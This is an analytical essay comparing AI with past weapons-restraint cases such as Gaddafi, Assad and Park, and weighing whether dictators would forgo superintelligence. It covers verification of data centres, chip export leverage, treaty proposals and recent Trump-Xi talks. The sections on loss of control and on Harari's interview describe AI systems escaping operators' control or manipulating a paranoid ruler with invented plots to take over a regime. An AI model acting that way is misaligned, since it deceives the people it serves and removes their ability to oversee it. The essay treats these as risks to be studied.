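Dictators who gave up dangerous weapons mostly gave up things they could manage without. Gaddafi handed over a nuclear programme that had never come close to producing a bomb, and Assad went on bombing Syrian towns with conventional explosives after giving up most of his chemical weapons. Their decisions help predict what rulers might do about AI only where AI shares the features that made those weapons tolerable to give up.

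Writers on AI most often compare it with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, and software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that the differences are informative too, because it is useful to know in advance that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Predicting such a failure requires knowing which difference undermines which cause of restraint.

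### What a ruler would be giving up

Generals who gave up poison gas still had artillery, which made a ban on gas easier to accept. Nuclear weapons are harder to replace, but Park could rely on American ones for protection, and de Klerk decided that he no longer needed any. Nothing else does the same work as AI at the same price, but slightly older AI can substitute for the most advanced AI. A ruler who never trained a leading model could still run an earlier or foreign one, and he would lose only the difference in capability. Whether he could accept that loss would depend on how fast the leading models were improving.

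Also, once a government is sure its nuclear arsenal could destroy an attacker's cities even after a surprise attack, more warheads add little to its safety. This logic is weaker in practice, since the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads before acting on it. Nobody has shown that the value of AI levels off in the same way. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, conjectures that extra computing power would keep its strategic value as long as rivals were advancing, which would push everyone to acquire as much as they could afford. He adds that in formal models of such races the outcome depends on the assumptions. His conjecture is plausible for contests such as finding software flaws before an enemy does, but less so for tasks such as recognising faces in a crowd, where a system only has to be good enough.

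AI also earns money during development. Gaddafi got nothing useful from his centrifuges in decades of trying, which made them easier to give up. A government that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and gets only part of the way may still own very profitable products, so it would have much less reason to abandon the project.

Fear of retaliation kept Hitler from using his nerve agents because an attack would have been unmistakable and Allied bombers could have retaliated within days. Most uses of AI involve no such unmistakable act, so some strategists would punish a state for building a system rather than for using it. Hatz describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers could all wreck one another's AI infrastructure, so none would dare seek dominance through superintelligence. This resembles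 Israel's 1981 raid on Saddam's reactor more than the stand-off over gas. Saddam responded to the raid by spending more on the bomb and hiding the work better.

### Watching one's own citizens

Project Coast and Assad's hidden rockets suggest that governments are slowest to give up weapons they can use at home. AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, can be useful against a crowd of protesters.

The best evidence comes from facial recognition in China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, matched reports of local unrest with police purchasing contracts and the software registered by the suppliers. Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. The economists then used the weather to test whether the AI reduced protest, because weather affects how readily people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that usually brought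 people out to protest had less effect where the police had accumulated more of this AI. AI bought by other government offices made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just due to those places being richer or better run.

The contracts also helped the industry. Within two years of winning its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a firm was producing about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent. Some of these were for commercial customers. The firm also became three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler who gave up this technology would therefore weaken his police and damage an export business.

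Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Facial recognition is also a modest technology by 2026 standards. Their results do not suggest that a ruler needs the most advanced general systems to watch his citizens, so he could keep his cameras and still decline to build superintelligence.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) emphasises how much AI reduces the labour of mass surveillance. That should appeal especially to personalist rulers, who tend to distrust their own police. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous agents can cross borders and break the law, secret police cannot frighten them into confessing, and automation may leave a regime with many idle and angry citizens. This may be right, but AI will help with surveillance sooner, and a ruler worried about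 next year's protests will probably give that more weight.

### Telling military use from civilian use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian uses of a technology can obstruct arms control in two ways. If its military form looks like its civilian form, other governments need close inspections to detect cheating. If the economy and the armed forces also use it for many purposes, inspectors will see much more than they came to check, and the host will want to keep them out. Governments can usually cope with either difficulty alone. When both are present, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone, any inspection close enough to be useful reveals too much for the host to accept.

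They tested the idea on 24 military technologies. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the same rockets and launch sites also served space flight. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit their missiles. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to distinguish from civilian technology, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on these weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

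Some scholars blame the first of those failures on worsening relations between the superpowers. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the same governments had signed a missile treaty that June. Their treatment of germ weapons is less convincing. They put modern biotechnology in the dead zone, where they expect agreements to fail, yet the Biological Weapons Convention exists. They argue that the treaty fits their theory because it has no proper verification. The Soviet record supports that description of the treaty, but a theory is hard to refute if both missing and defective agreements count as evidence for it.

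Their argument explains why inspectors can enter a chemical plant. A pesticide factory may resemble a nerve agent factory, and chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. But armies had few uses for chemical weapons, and an inspector in a chemical plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Similarly, the centrifuges in a uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material but have few other uses, so inspectors learn little beyond the nuclear programme itself. When West German officials discussed inspections in 1967, they feared that the Soviets would steal nuclear know-how, but did not mention any wider danger to their defences. Inspectors can also measure how far a government has enriched its uranium, which is why Iran found its uranium enriched to 60 per cent so hard to explain.

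Data centres present both difficulties. The same chips can serve a bank, a search engine or an army. An inspector would have to examine the computing closely to learn its purpose, and might see a company's models, its customers' secrets and some of the army's plans in the process. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They suggest regulating how states use such technologies rather than which ones they possess, but concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

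Their pessimism applies most strongly to an agreement that bans military AI and permits the rest. Governments could instead limit the amount of computation used to train any model, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then need to know how much computing took place but not what it was for. This would avoid much of the detection problem, but a major drawback is that everyone would lose civilian benefits along with military ones. Governments would also still have to let inspectors into data centres.

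### A comparison across eight dimensions

Dasdan, a technology consultant in California, published a wider comparison in December 2025 and revised it in November 2026. He concludes that, on most of the eight dimensions he considers, the prospects for coordination are worse for AI than they were for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The comparison rests on his own qualitative judgements.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
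|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Overlap of military and economic motives | Mainly military, beside a large civilian industry | Mainly military, beside a civilian power sector | Both motives together |
| Separating civilian from military use | Possible to a limited extent | Possible to a limited extent; enrichment partly observable | Impossible |
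| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons, none for biological | Materials are observable | Difficult, though large computing sites are partly observable |
| Reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for leading systems, lower for copying and using them |
| Time available | Decades before a comprehensive treaty | Decades before a comprehensive treaty | Possibly less |

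Counting rows exaggerates the difference, because the first three mostly record the same fact, that AI is valuable in civilian life. Verification looks easier for AI than for biological weapons, because a government can regrow a germ arsenal from a small sample, while training a leading model takes a building full of chips. Leading AI systems are also harder to build than chemical or biological weapons, by Dasdan's own entries, which should help limit the number of owners. His last row compares decades that historians can count with a period that has not happened yet, as he acknowledges.

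Reputations can change as well. Armies used gas on a large scale in 1915. Governments banned its use in 1925 but did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1993. The taboo that now helps inspectors developed after people had seen what gas did. AI may not always confer prestige, but waiting for a disaster to change that would be unwise.

Despite these objections, a narrower version of Dasdan's verdict holds. AI is harder to give up than the older weapons because it is worth so much more to its owner, but it is not harder to detect than all of them. His comparison is also about agreements among rivals, whereas de Klerk disarmed without asking anyone else to do the same. A ruler who thought advanced AI endangered him could give it up unilaterally, even if a treaty was unlikely.

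### What outsiders can see

Leading AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site must be to escape notice, measuring size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually pick it out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. The threshold of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below.

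These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could conceal sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to hide.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Four of the proposals they compare would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. As a rough guide, suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A site with *N* chips then reaches a limit of *C* operations after a time *T*, in seconds, of

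*T* = *C* / (*N* × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest limit in about three days but take about eight years to pass the highest. A site with 100,000 chips would pass the highest in under ten months. A high limit is therefore much easier to enforce than a low one. But better algorithms keep reducing the amount of computation that a given ability requires, so governments would have to lower the limit over time, and smaller sites could then pass it.

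Inspectors could also count chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has found the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, but it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. As with Iraq's missing shells, the gap would prove little, because a missing chip might be in a secret data centre or on a scrapheap.

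Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is doing there. Koopmanschap and Barten would rely on resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and would rerun declared jobs to see whether the results matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a whole cluster of chips and the outside world, instead of each processor. This would give inspectors raw evidence to check against the operator's account. These methods are promising, but the research field is young and has nothing like the IAEA's decades of practice. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not examine how China and the United States would check each other, or what would happen after someone was caught cheating, although Assad's case shows that a ruler who is caught may face few consequences.

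Outsiders could hardly verify that a government had destroyed a trained AI model. The model is a set of files, and a government that deletes them in front of witnesses may have kept a copy. Inspectors have a better chance of confirming that a government never started a large training run, or that it stopped one early.

### Chips as leverage

The United States could pressure Park because he needed its loans, reactor fuel and troops. Advanced chips create a similar dependence. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Several proposals that Hatz reviews would control chips much as governments control fissile material.

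A government that controls the supply of chips may not use that control to demand restraint. In July 2026 the United States allowed the government and approved companies of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, to obtain advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Commerce Department cited the country's decades of help against Iran and its "key role" during the strikes that began in February, as well as trade and investment. The department finalised an AI export rule in November, so the terms may have changed since (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). In July, at least, Washington was using chips to reward an ally. Threatening the same ally over the size of a training run would be awkward, just as Kissinger hesitated to press Park.

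American motives have also changed since the 1970s, when the United States wanted fewer countries to have plutonium. Its companies now make money when more countries buy their chips. A chip also keeps working after delivery, whereas a reactor needs fresh fuel. Some engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless the supplier renews a licence, which would keep buyers dependent on the supplier. A ruler who understood this would have a reason to look for another supplier.

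Such leverage is weakest against a large state that can build its own industry, as Mao's China did for the bomb after losing Soviet help. Advanced chips may be harder to make than a first bomb, since ASML's machines have no rival, but Dasdan points out that more efficient methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less hardware. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released small reasoning models in early 2025, as an example of how abilities spread beyond the original developer. Control over chips might stop a small state and could probably delay a determined great power, and even delay would have some value, as it did with Park.

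### Technologies that people resisted

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, thinks people underestimate how often governments and companies have turned down powerful technologies. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a 10,000-megaton bomb that Edward Teller wanted to build, and OGAS, an early Soviet plan for something like the internet, which a committee cancelled. The weapons that governments dropped are much less well known than those they built, and people later assume that the abandoned ones could never have worked.

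Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint and says that many need much more analysis. The list can correct a bias towards remembering failures of restraint, but it cannot show how common restraint is, since it leaves out the technologies that everyone pursued. Some projects were dropped because of cost or office politics, and Maas sees real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few. Governments found it easier to stop when a technology needed a long and uncertain effort with nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judges these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

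A paper by the research group AI Impacts, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, studies fewer cases in more depth: geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The potential benefits were very large, up to $10 trillion a year for geoengineering. Social norms held people back, especially when regulators enforced them. Once the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Scientists also had unusual influence while a field was young, but AI is well past that stage.

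The group's main doubt about its own evidence is that no single person or company would have captured most of these benefits. A company that cools the planet cannot charge everyone who benefits, but a company with a better AI model can charge for it. The temptation to build AI is therefore stronger than the temptations in these cases, even where the total benefit to society is similar.

None of the three cases is a weapon. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as plausible examples of resistance in some countries and at some times, but has not investigated them. Its findings also come largely from countries where protesters, courts and independent review boards can obstruct a government. A dictator can ignore or arrest such people, and AI Impacts gives Soviet germ weapons as the best example of a government secretly doing what others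 condemn.

The group also warns that the restraint countries showed over nuclear power might be too little for AI. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so every station a country decides not to build makes the world a little safer. But if a single very capable AI system could endanger everyone, restraint by most governments would not be enough.

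## Whether rulers would hold back from superintelligence

Some writers think self-preservation would be enough to stop even a ruthless ruler from building a superintelligence. They are worried about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. There is little historical evidence on this. The one story of a dictator imagining a runaway technology is Hitler's joke about setting the globe on fire, and it gives no sign that fear restrained him.

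### Rulers who would die too

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everybody. In an online companion to the book, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they answer the objection that some government would cheat on a ban. They say a ruler who understood the danger would gain nothing by cheating, because he and his children would die with everyone else. They concede that a ruler might gamble if he thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of making him rich and powerful and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, but accept that some leaders may believe them.

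This argument assumes only that a ruler wants to stay alive, as Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein both very much did. He need not be kind, keep his promises or care about other countries. The danger from superintelligence also differs from that of nuclear weapons, which endanger their owner mainly by provoking other people.

But the argument depends heavily on the ruler being almost certain that he would die, and few experts are that certain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, says that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 per cent. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. A ruler who consulted widely would hear odds much closer to the gambler's than to those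 of Yudkowsky and Soares.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But North Korea did build them, and building and running a superintelligence is already the dangerous step, so a ruler who copied North Korea would stop too late.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on threats to deter leaders who remain unconvinced. They argue that even a sceptical ruler would probably not defy the United States, China, Russia and several other powers if those countries said clearly that they would treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their lives. They would accept military force as a last resort, and cite the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent is not encouraging, because inspectors know less about Iran's uranium now than they did before the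 bombing.

### A servant stronger than his master

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives dictators a reason to be cautious about AI even if they don't believe it could cause human extinction. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview about his book *Nexus*, he says that the biggest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but there was always a danger that the people around an emperor would overthrow him or make him their puppet. A dictator who gave AI too much power, he says, would have created "something more powerful than himself that he does not know how to control".

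Harari also thinks an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, because it would need to manipulate only the dictator, who is probably paranoid. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors, the press and large companies.

Harari's first point fits Way and Weeks's picture of personalist rulers, who distrust their own subordinates. Such a ruler would not need a scientist to explain why he should distrust a powerful system he did not understand. Harari's argument could therefore persuade someone who dismissed Yudkowsky and Soares entirely. Harari himself considers it extremely unlikely that a single computer would decide to kill everyone.

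However, the same distrust might make AI more attractive. A ruler who fears his generals may prefer software because he assumes it has no ambitions of its own. Harari says in the same interview that AI could make centralised states work better than they did in the Soviet era, and that a future Ceaușescu would not need millions of agents to spy on Romanians. A ruler who is easy to manipulate may also not notice that he has reason to fear AI. An AI that wrote his intelligence reports could turn him against his loyal officers by inventing plots.

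Harari's warning seems more likely to affect how a dictator uses AI than whether he builds it. He might keep it out of the army's chain of command, or give rival agencies separate systems. These precautions would make sense for him, but they would do little to protect anyone else if the system were capable enough to escape them.

### Racing as a danger to the racer

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that the first state to build one would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

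One danger is war, because a superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear forces would leave that rival defenceless and give it good reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished. Secrecy might prevent this, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. A rival whose spies can get in can steal the results and keep up, so keeping spies out would give it more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. A game is weak evidence of what governments would do, but Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria for similar reasons.

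Another risk is loss of control. To give its owner a decisive advantage, a superintelligent system would have to improve so quickly that rivals could not catch up. Safety researchers would then have very little time to adapt their methods, and competition would draw people and money away from their work.

The last danger they describe is that a superintelligence would end American democracy by giving enormous power to whoever ran it. A dictator would not mind losing checks and balances, but by the same reasoning he should worry that the head of the project, or the security agency guarding it, might become stronger than he was. Park Chung-hee could cancel his bomb project because the fifty or so people working on the warhead had no power over him. A dictator might find it much harder to cancel a superintelligence project that was close to success.

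Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table has the 2 and the 0 swapped, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other state did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

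Much depends on the payoff for building alone. If it were 9, a state would hold back only if it were more than half sure that the other would too. Above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman keep this payoff low because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or upheaval at home. A ruler who doubts those dangers will give it a much higher value.

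They also describe a case in which fear of a rival outweighs fear of the technology. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. They regard a Chinese superintelligence as no better than extinction. Building gives them a 90 per cent chance of an acceptable outcome and waiting gives them 80, so they build. Adding a separate 10 per cent chance that building provokes a disastrous war reduces the 90 to 81, which still favours building. A further 10 per cent chance of a coup by the people running the project reduces it to about 73, so they should wait. The decision therefore depends on small differences between probabilities that nobody can measure.

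### How much risk a ruler might accept

A simpler calculation shows how a ruler's circumstances affect the risk he will take. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let a successful superintelligence be worth 1 to him and loss of control 0, and let *s* be the value he puts on abstaining. If *p* is the risk of losing control, building is worth 1 − *p* on average, so he goes ahead when

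*p* < 1 − *s*

A ruler who is comfortable in office and faces no rival might set *s* at 0.9, because he already has most of what he wants. He would then stop once the risk reached 10 per cent. If abstaining means defeat by a rival, he might set *s* at only 0.4 and accept a risk of up to 60 per cent.

Most rulers would be somewhere in between. If *r* is the chance that a rival builds the system and wins, then *s* = (1 − *r*) × 0.9 + *r* × 0.4. The table also includes a ruler with no foreign rival who thinks he has an even chance of being overthrown and killed if he doesn't build the system.

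| Ruler's situation | *s* | Highest risk he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, no rival building | 0.9 | 10% |
| 50% chance that a rival builds and wins | 0.65 | 35% |
| The same rival, but an agreement cuts the chance to 10% | 0.85 | 15% |
| No rival, 50% chance of overthrow and death | 0.45 | 55% |
| Certain defeat if he abstains | 0.4 | 60% |

The agreement helps only as far as he believes it will hold. If he still thought his rival had a 50% chance of building superintelligence under the treaty, *s* would be 0.65. He would also need an assurance, as Gaddafi thought he had, that other governments would not exploit his restraint.

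The table probably understates the pressure from a rival, because a rival could lose control too, so abstaining does not keep the ruler safe. If the rival's system would be just as dangerous, the risk he accepts in the second row rises from 35 to about 44 per cent. If he is certain that the rival will go ahead, and that only one of them will build, he would rather build it himself at any risk short of 100 per cent. This is the strongest argument for racing, and it is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because believing in the danger does not make a ruler hold back if he thinks somebody else will build the system.

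The calculation also counts only the ruler's own fate. A dictator who expects rebels to kill him if he loses office may regard human extinction as no worse, since he would die either way, though it would be far worse for everyone else. A dictator without de Klerk's prospect of a safe retirement would therefore have less reason to be careful.

### What the ruler hears

A ruler can compare the risk with his limit only if he knows roughly what the risk is. He will learn about it largely from people whose budgets and careers depend on the project. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and the true risk is 30 per cent, but his experts tell him it is 5 per cent. He goes ahead, though he would have stopped if he had known the true risk. AI companies in democracies have a similar temptation to play down the danger, but their employees can resign and talk to reporters without going to prison.

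Officials may also exaggerate what rivals are doing, as Ken Alibek's superiors wanted him to do with American germ weapons. An AI project's managers could do the same to justify their spending. The ruler would then underestimate the danger of building and overestimate the danger of holding back, both of which would push him towards building.

False information can also restrain a ruler, and Otto Ambros's mistaken briefing about tabun may have had that effect on Hitler. An AI scientist could exaggerate the danger to a dictator for good reasons, at some risk to himself. The ruler also has sources outside his government, because foreign scientists discuss the dangers of AI in public, whereas the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere worked in secret. But he may suspect that foreign warnings are a trick to slow him down, just as Alibek and his colleagues suspected a trick when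 Nixon renounced germ weapons.

### Inspections, sabotage and an end date

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to reduce a ruler's fear of his rivals. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also restrict algorithm research, because better algorithms could otherwise undermine these limits. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

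The drafters assume the two governments will not trust each other, so each could run its own checks in addition to the coalition's. They also want the halt to cover every country. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and the coalition's powers could help authoritarian governments. A dictator may find the inspections hardest to accept, since the same data centres that inspectors visit could be running his surveillance. The researchers also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. In November 2025 they judged that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once,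 but warned that advances in AI could weaken it, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead. It introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any bid for dominance, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. The three writers think the major powers are already in this position because AI projects are easy to damage. The plan's main advantage is that it needs neither trust nor a signed treaty.

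Sabotage may stop a project without deterring the ruler who ordered it. In the illustration above, suppose sabotage has an even chance of success and, if it succeeds, leaves him where he would have been had he abstained. He then loses nothing by trying, so the threat does not change his decision. It deters him only if a failed attempt leaves him worse off than abstaining. If it leaves him 0.1 worse off, the ruler facing certain defeat accepts a risk of up to 50 per cent instead of 60. A threat that deterred him much more would have to be so severe that carrying it out would start a war.

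Hendrycks and his co-authors think the vulnerability of data centres promotes stability, while Katzke and Futerman think it is likely to cause war. Who is right depends on whether a nuclear-armed state would retaliate for an attack on its most valuable data centres, and there is little reason to be confident that it would not.

A government deciding whether to sign a treaty would also want to know when the restrictions would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, looks at earlier treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons and on the environment. None specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly covered what happens when one member wants to leave.

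Finke considers several ways of ending an AI agreement. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge when AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with the panel and would dislike being bound by it. He recommends a fixed period, with a new organisation set up at the start. After the period ended, the organisation would specify the conditions for raising the limit on training, probably in several steps. A member could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a leading data centre.

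This could make signing easier, because a ruler loses less by giving something up for a time than by giving it up for good. The notice period is a weaker protection, since it restrains only governments that leave openly. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but broke it in secret. Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating would be damage to a government's reputation. Assad's example suggests that some rulers would not worry about their reputations.

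### What leaders have said and promised

No government has adopted any of these plans. Vladimir Putin set out Russia's position at the AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026. About ten years earlier, he had said that the leader in AI would become master of the world. The news site Infox reported that he repeated this claim. The business outlet RBC reported that he revised it, saying that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority unless people and autonomous systems work together. He may have recalled the old remark and then qualified it.

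Putin acknowledged that AI could become a more powerful tool for doing harm, including in war, according to the state agency RIA Novosti. But Life.ru reported that he said Russia should support AI and not try to stop progress with bans, and Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) says he wants it throughout the economy. Infox reported that he was most worried that someone abroad could press a button and make everything in Russia stop working. This fear of foreign technology gives him a reason to build Russian systems.

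Donald Trump has talked about AI mainly as a race. In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes him saying in July, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Greminger still thinks a shared instinct for self-preservation could bring America and China together, and notes that Xi Jinping called for measures against AI risks the same month.

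Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails earlier in the year without signing anything (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). They met again at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", apparently meaning without new restrictions. Xi said their countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI was "always under human control". The meeting was the first time the two had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

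Their officials were more cooperative than Trump's public statements suggested. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an AI dialogue that the two governments held around the time of the summit. Afterwards, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

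The results of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are less clear. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) says Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so his interest in it may mean less than it seems.

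The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a more specific agreement between the presidents, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such an agreement. It says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but attributes the call for human control of AI only to Xi. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

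Even if Bessent described it accurately, the agreement covers how armies use AI, so either country could honour it and still build a superintelligence. His other remarks were about winning, and he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own.

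Xi speaks more cautiously about AI than Trump does, but that is weak evidence that he fears it more. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so Xi has more to gain from slowing the race, while Trump has an incentive to keep it going. Offering a concession, such as letting foreign inspectors into China's largest data centres, would be better evidence of Xi's intentions. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
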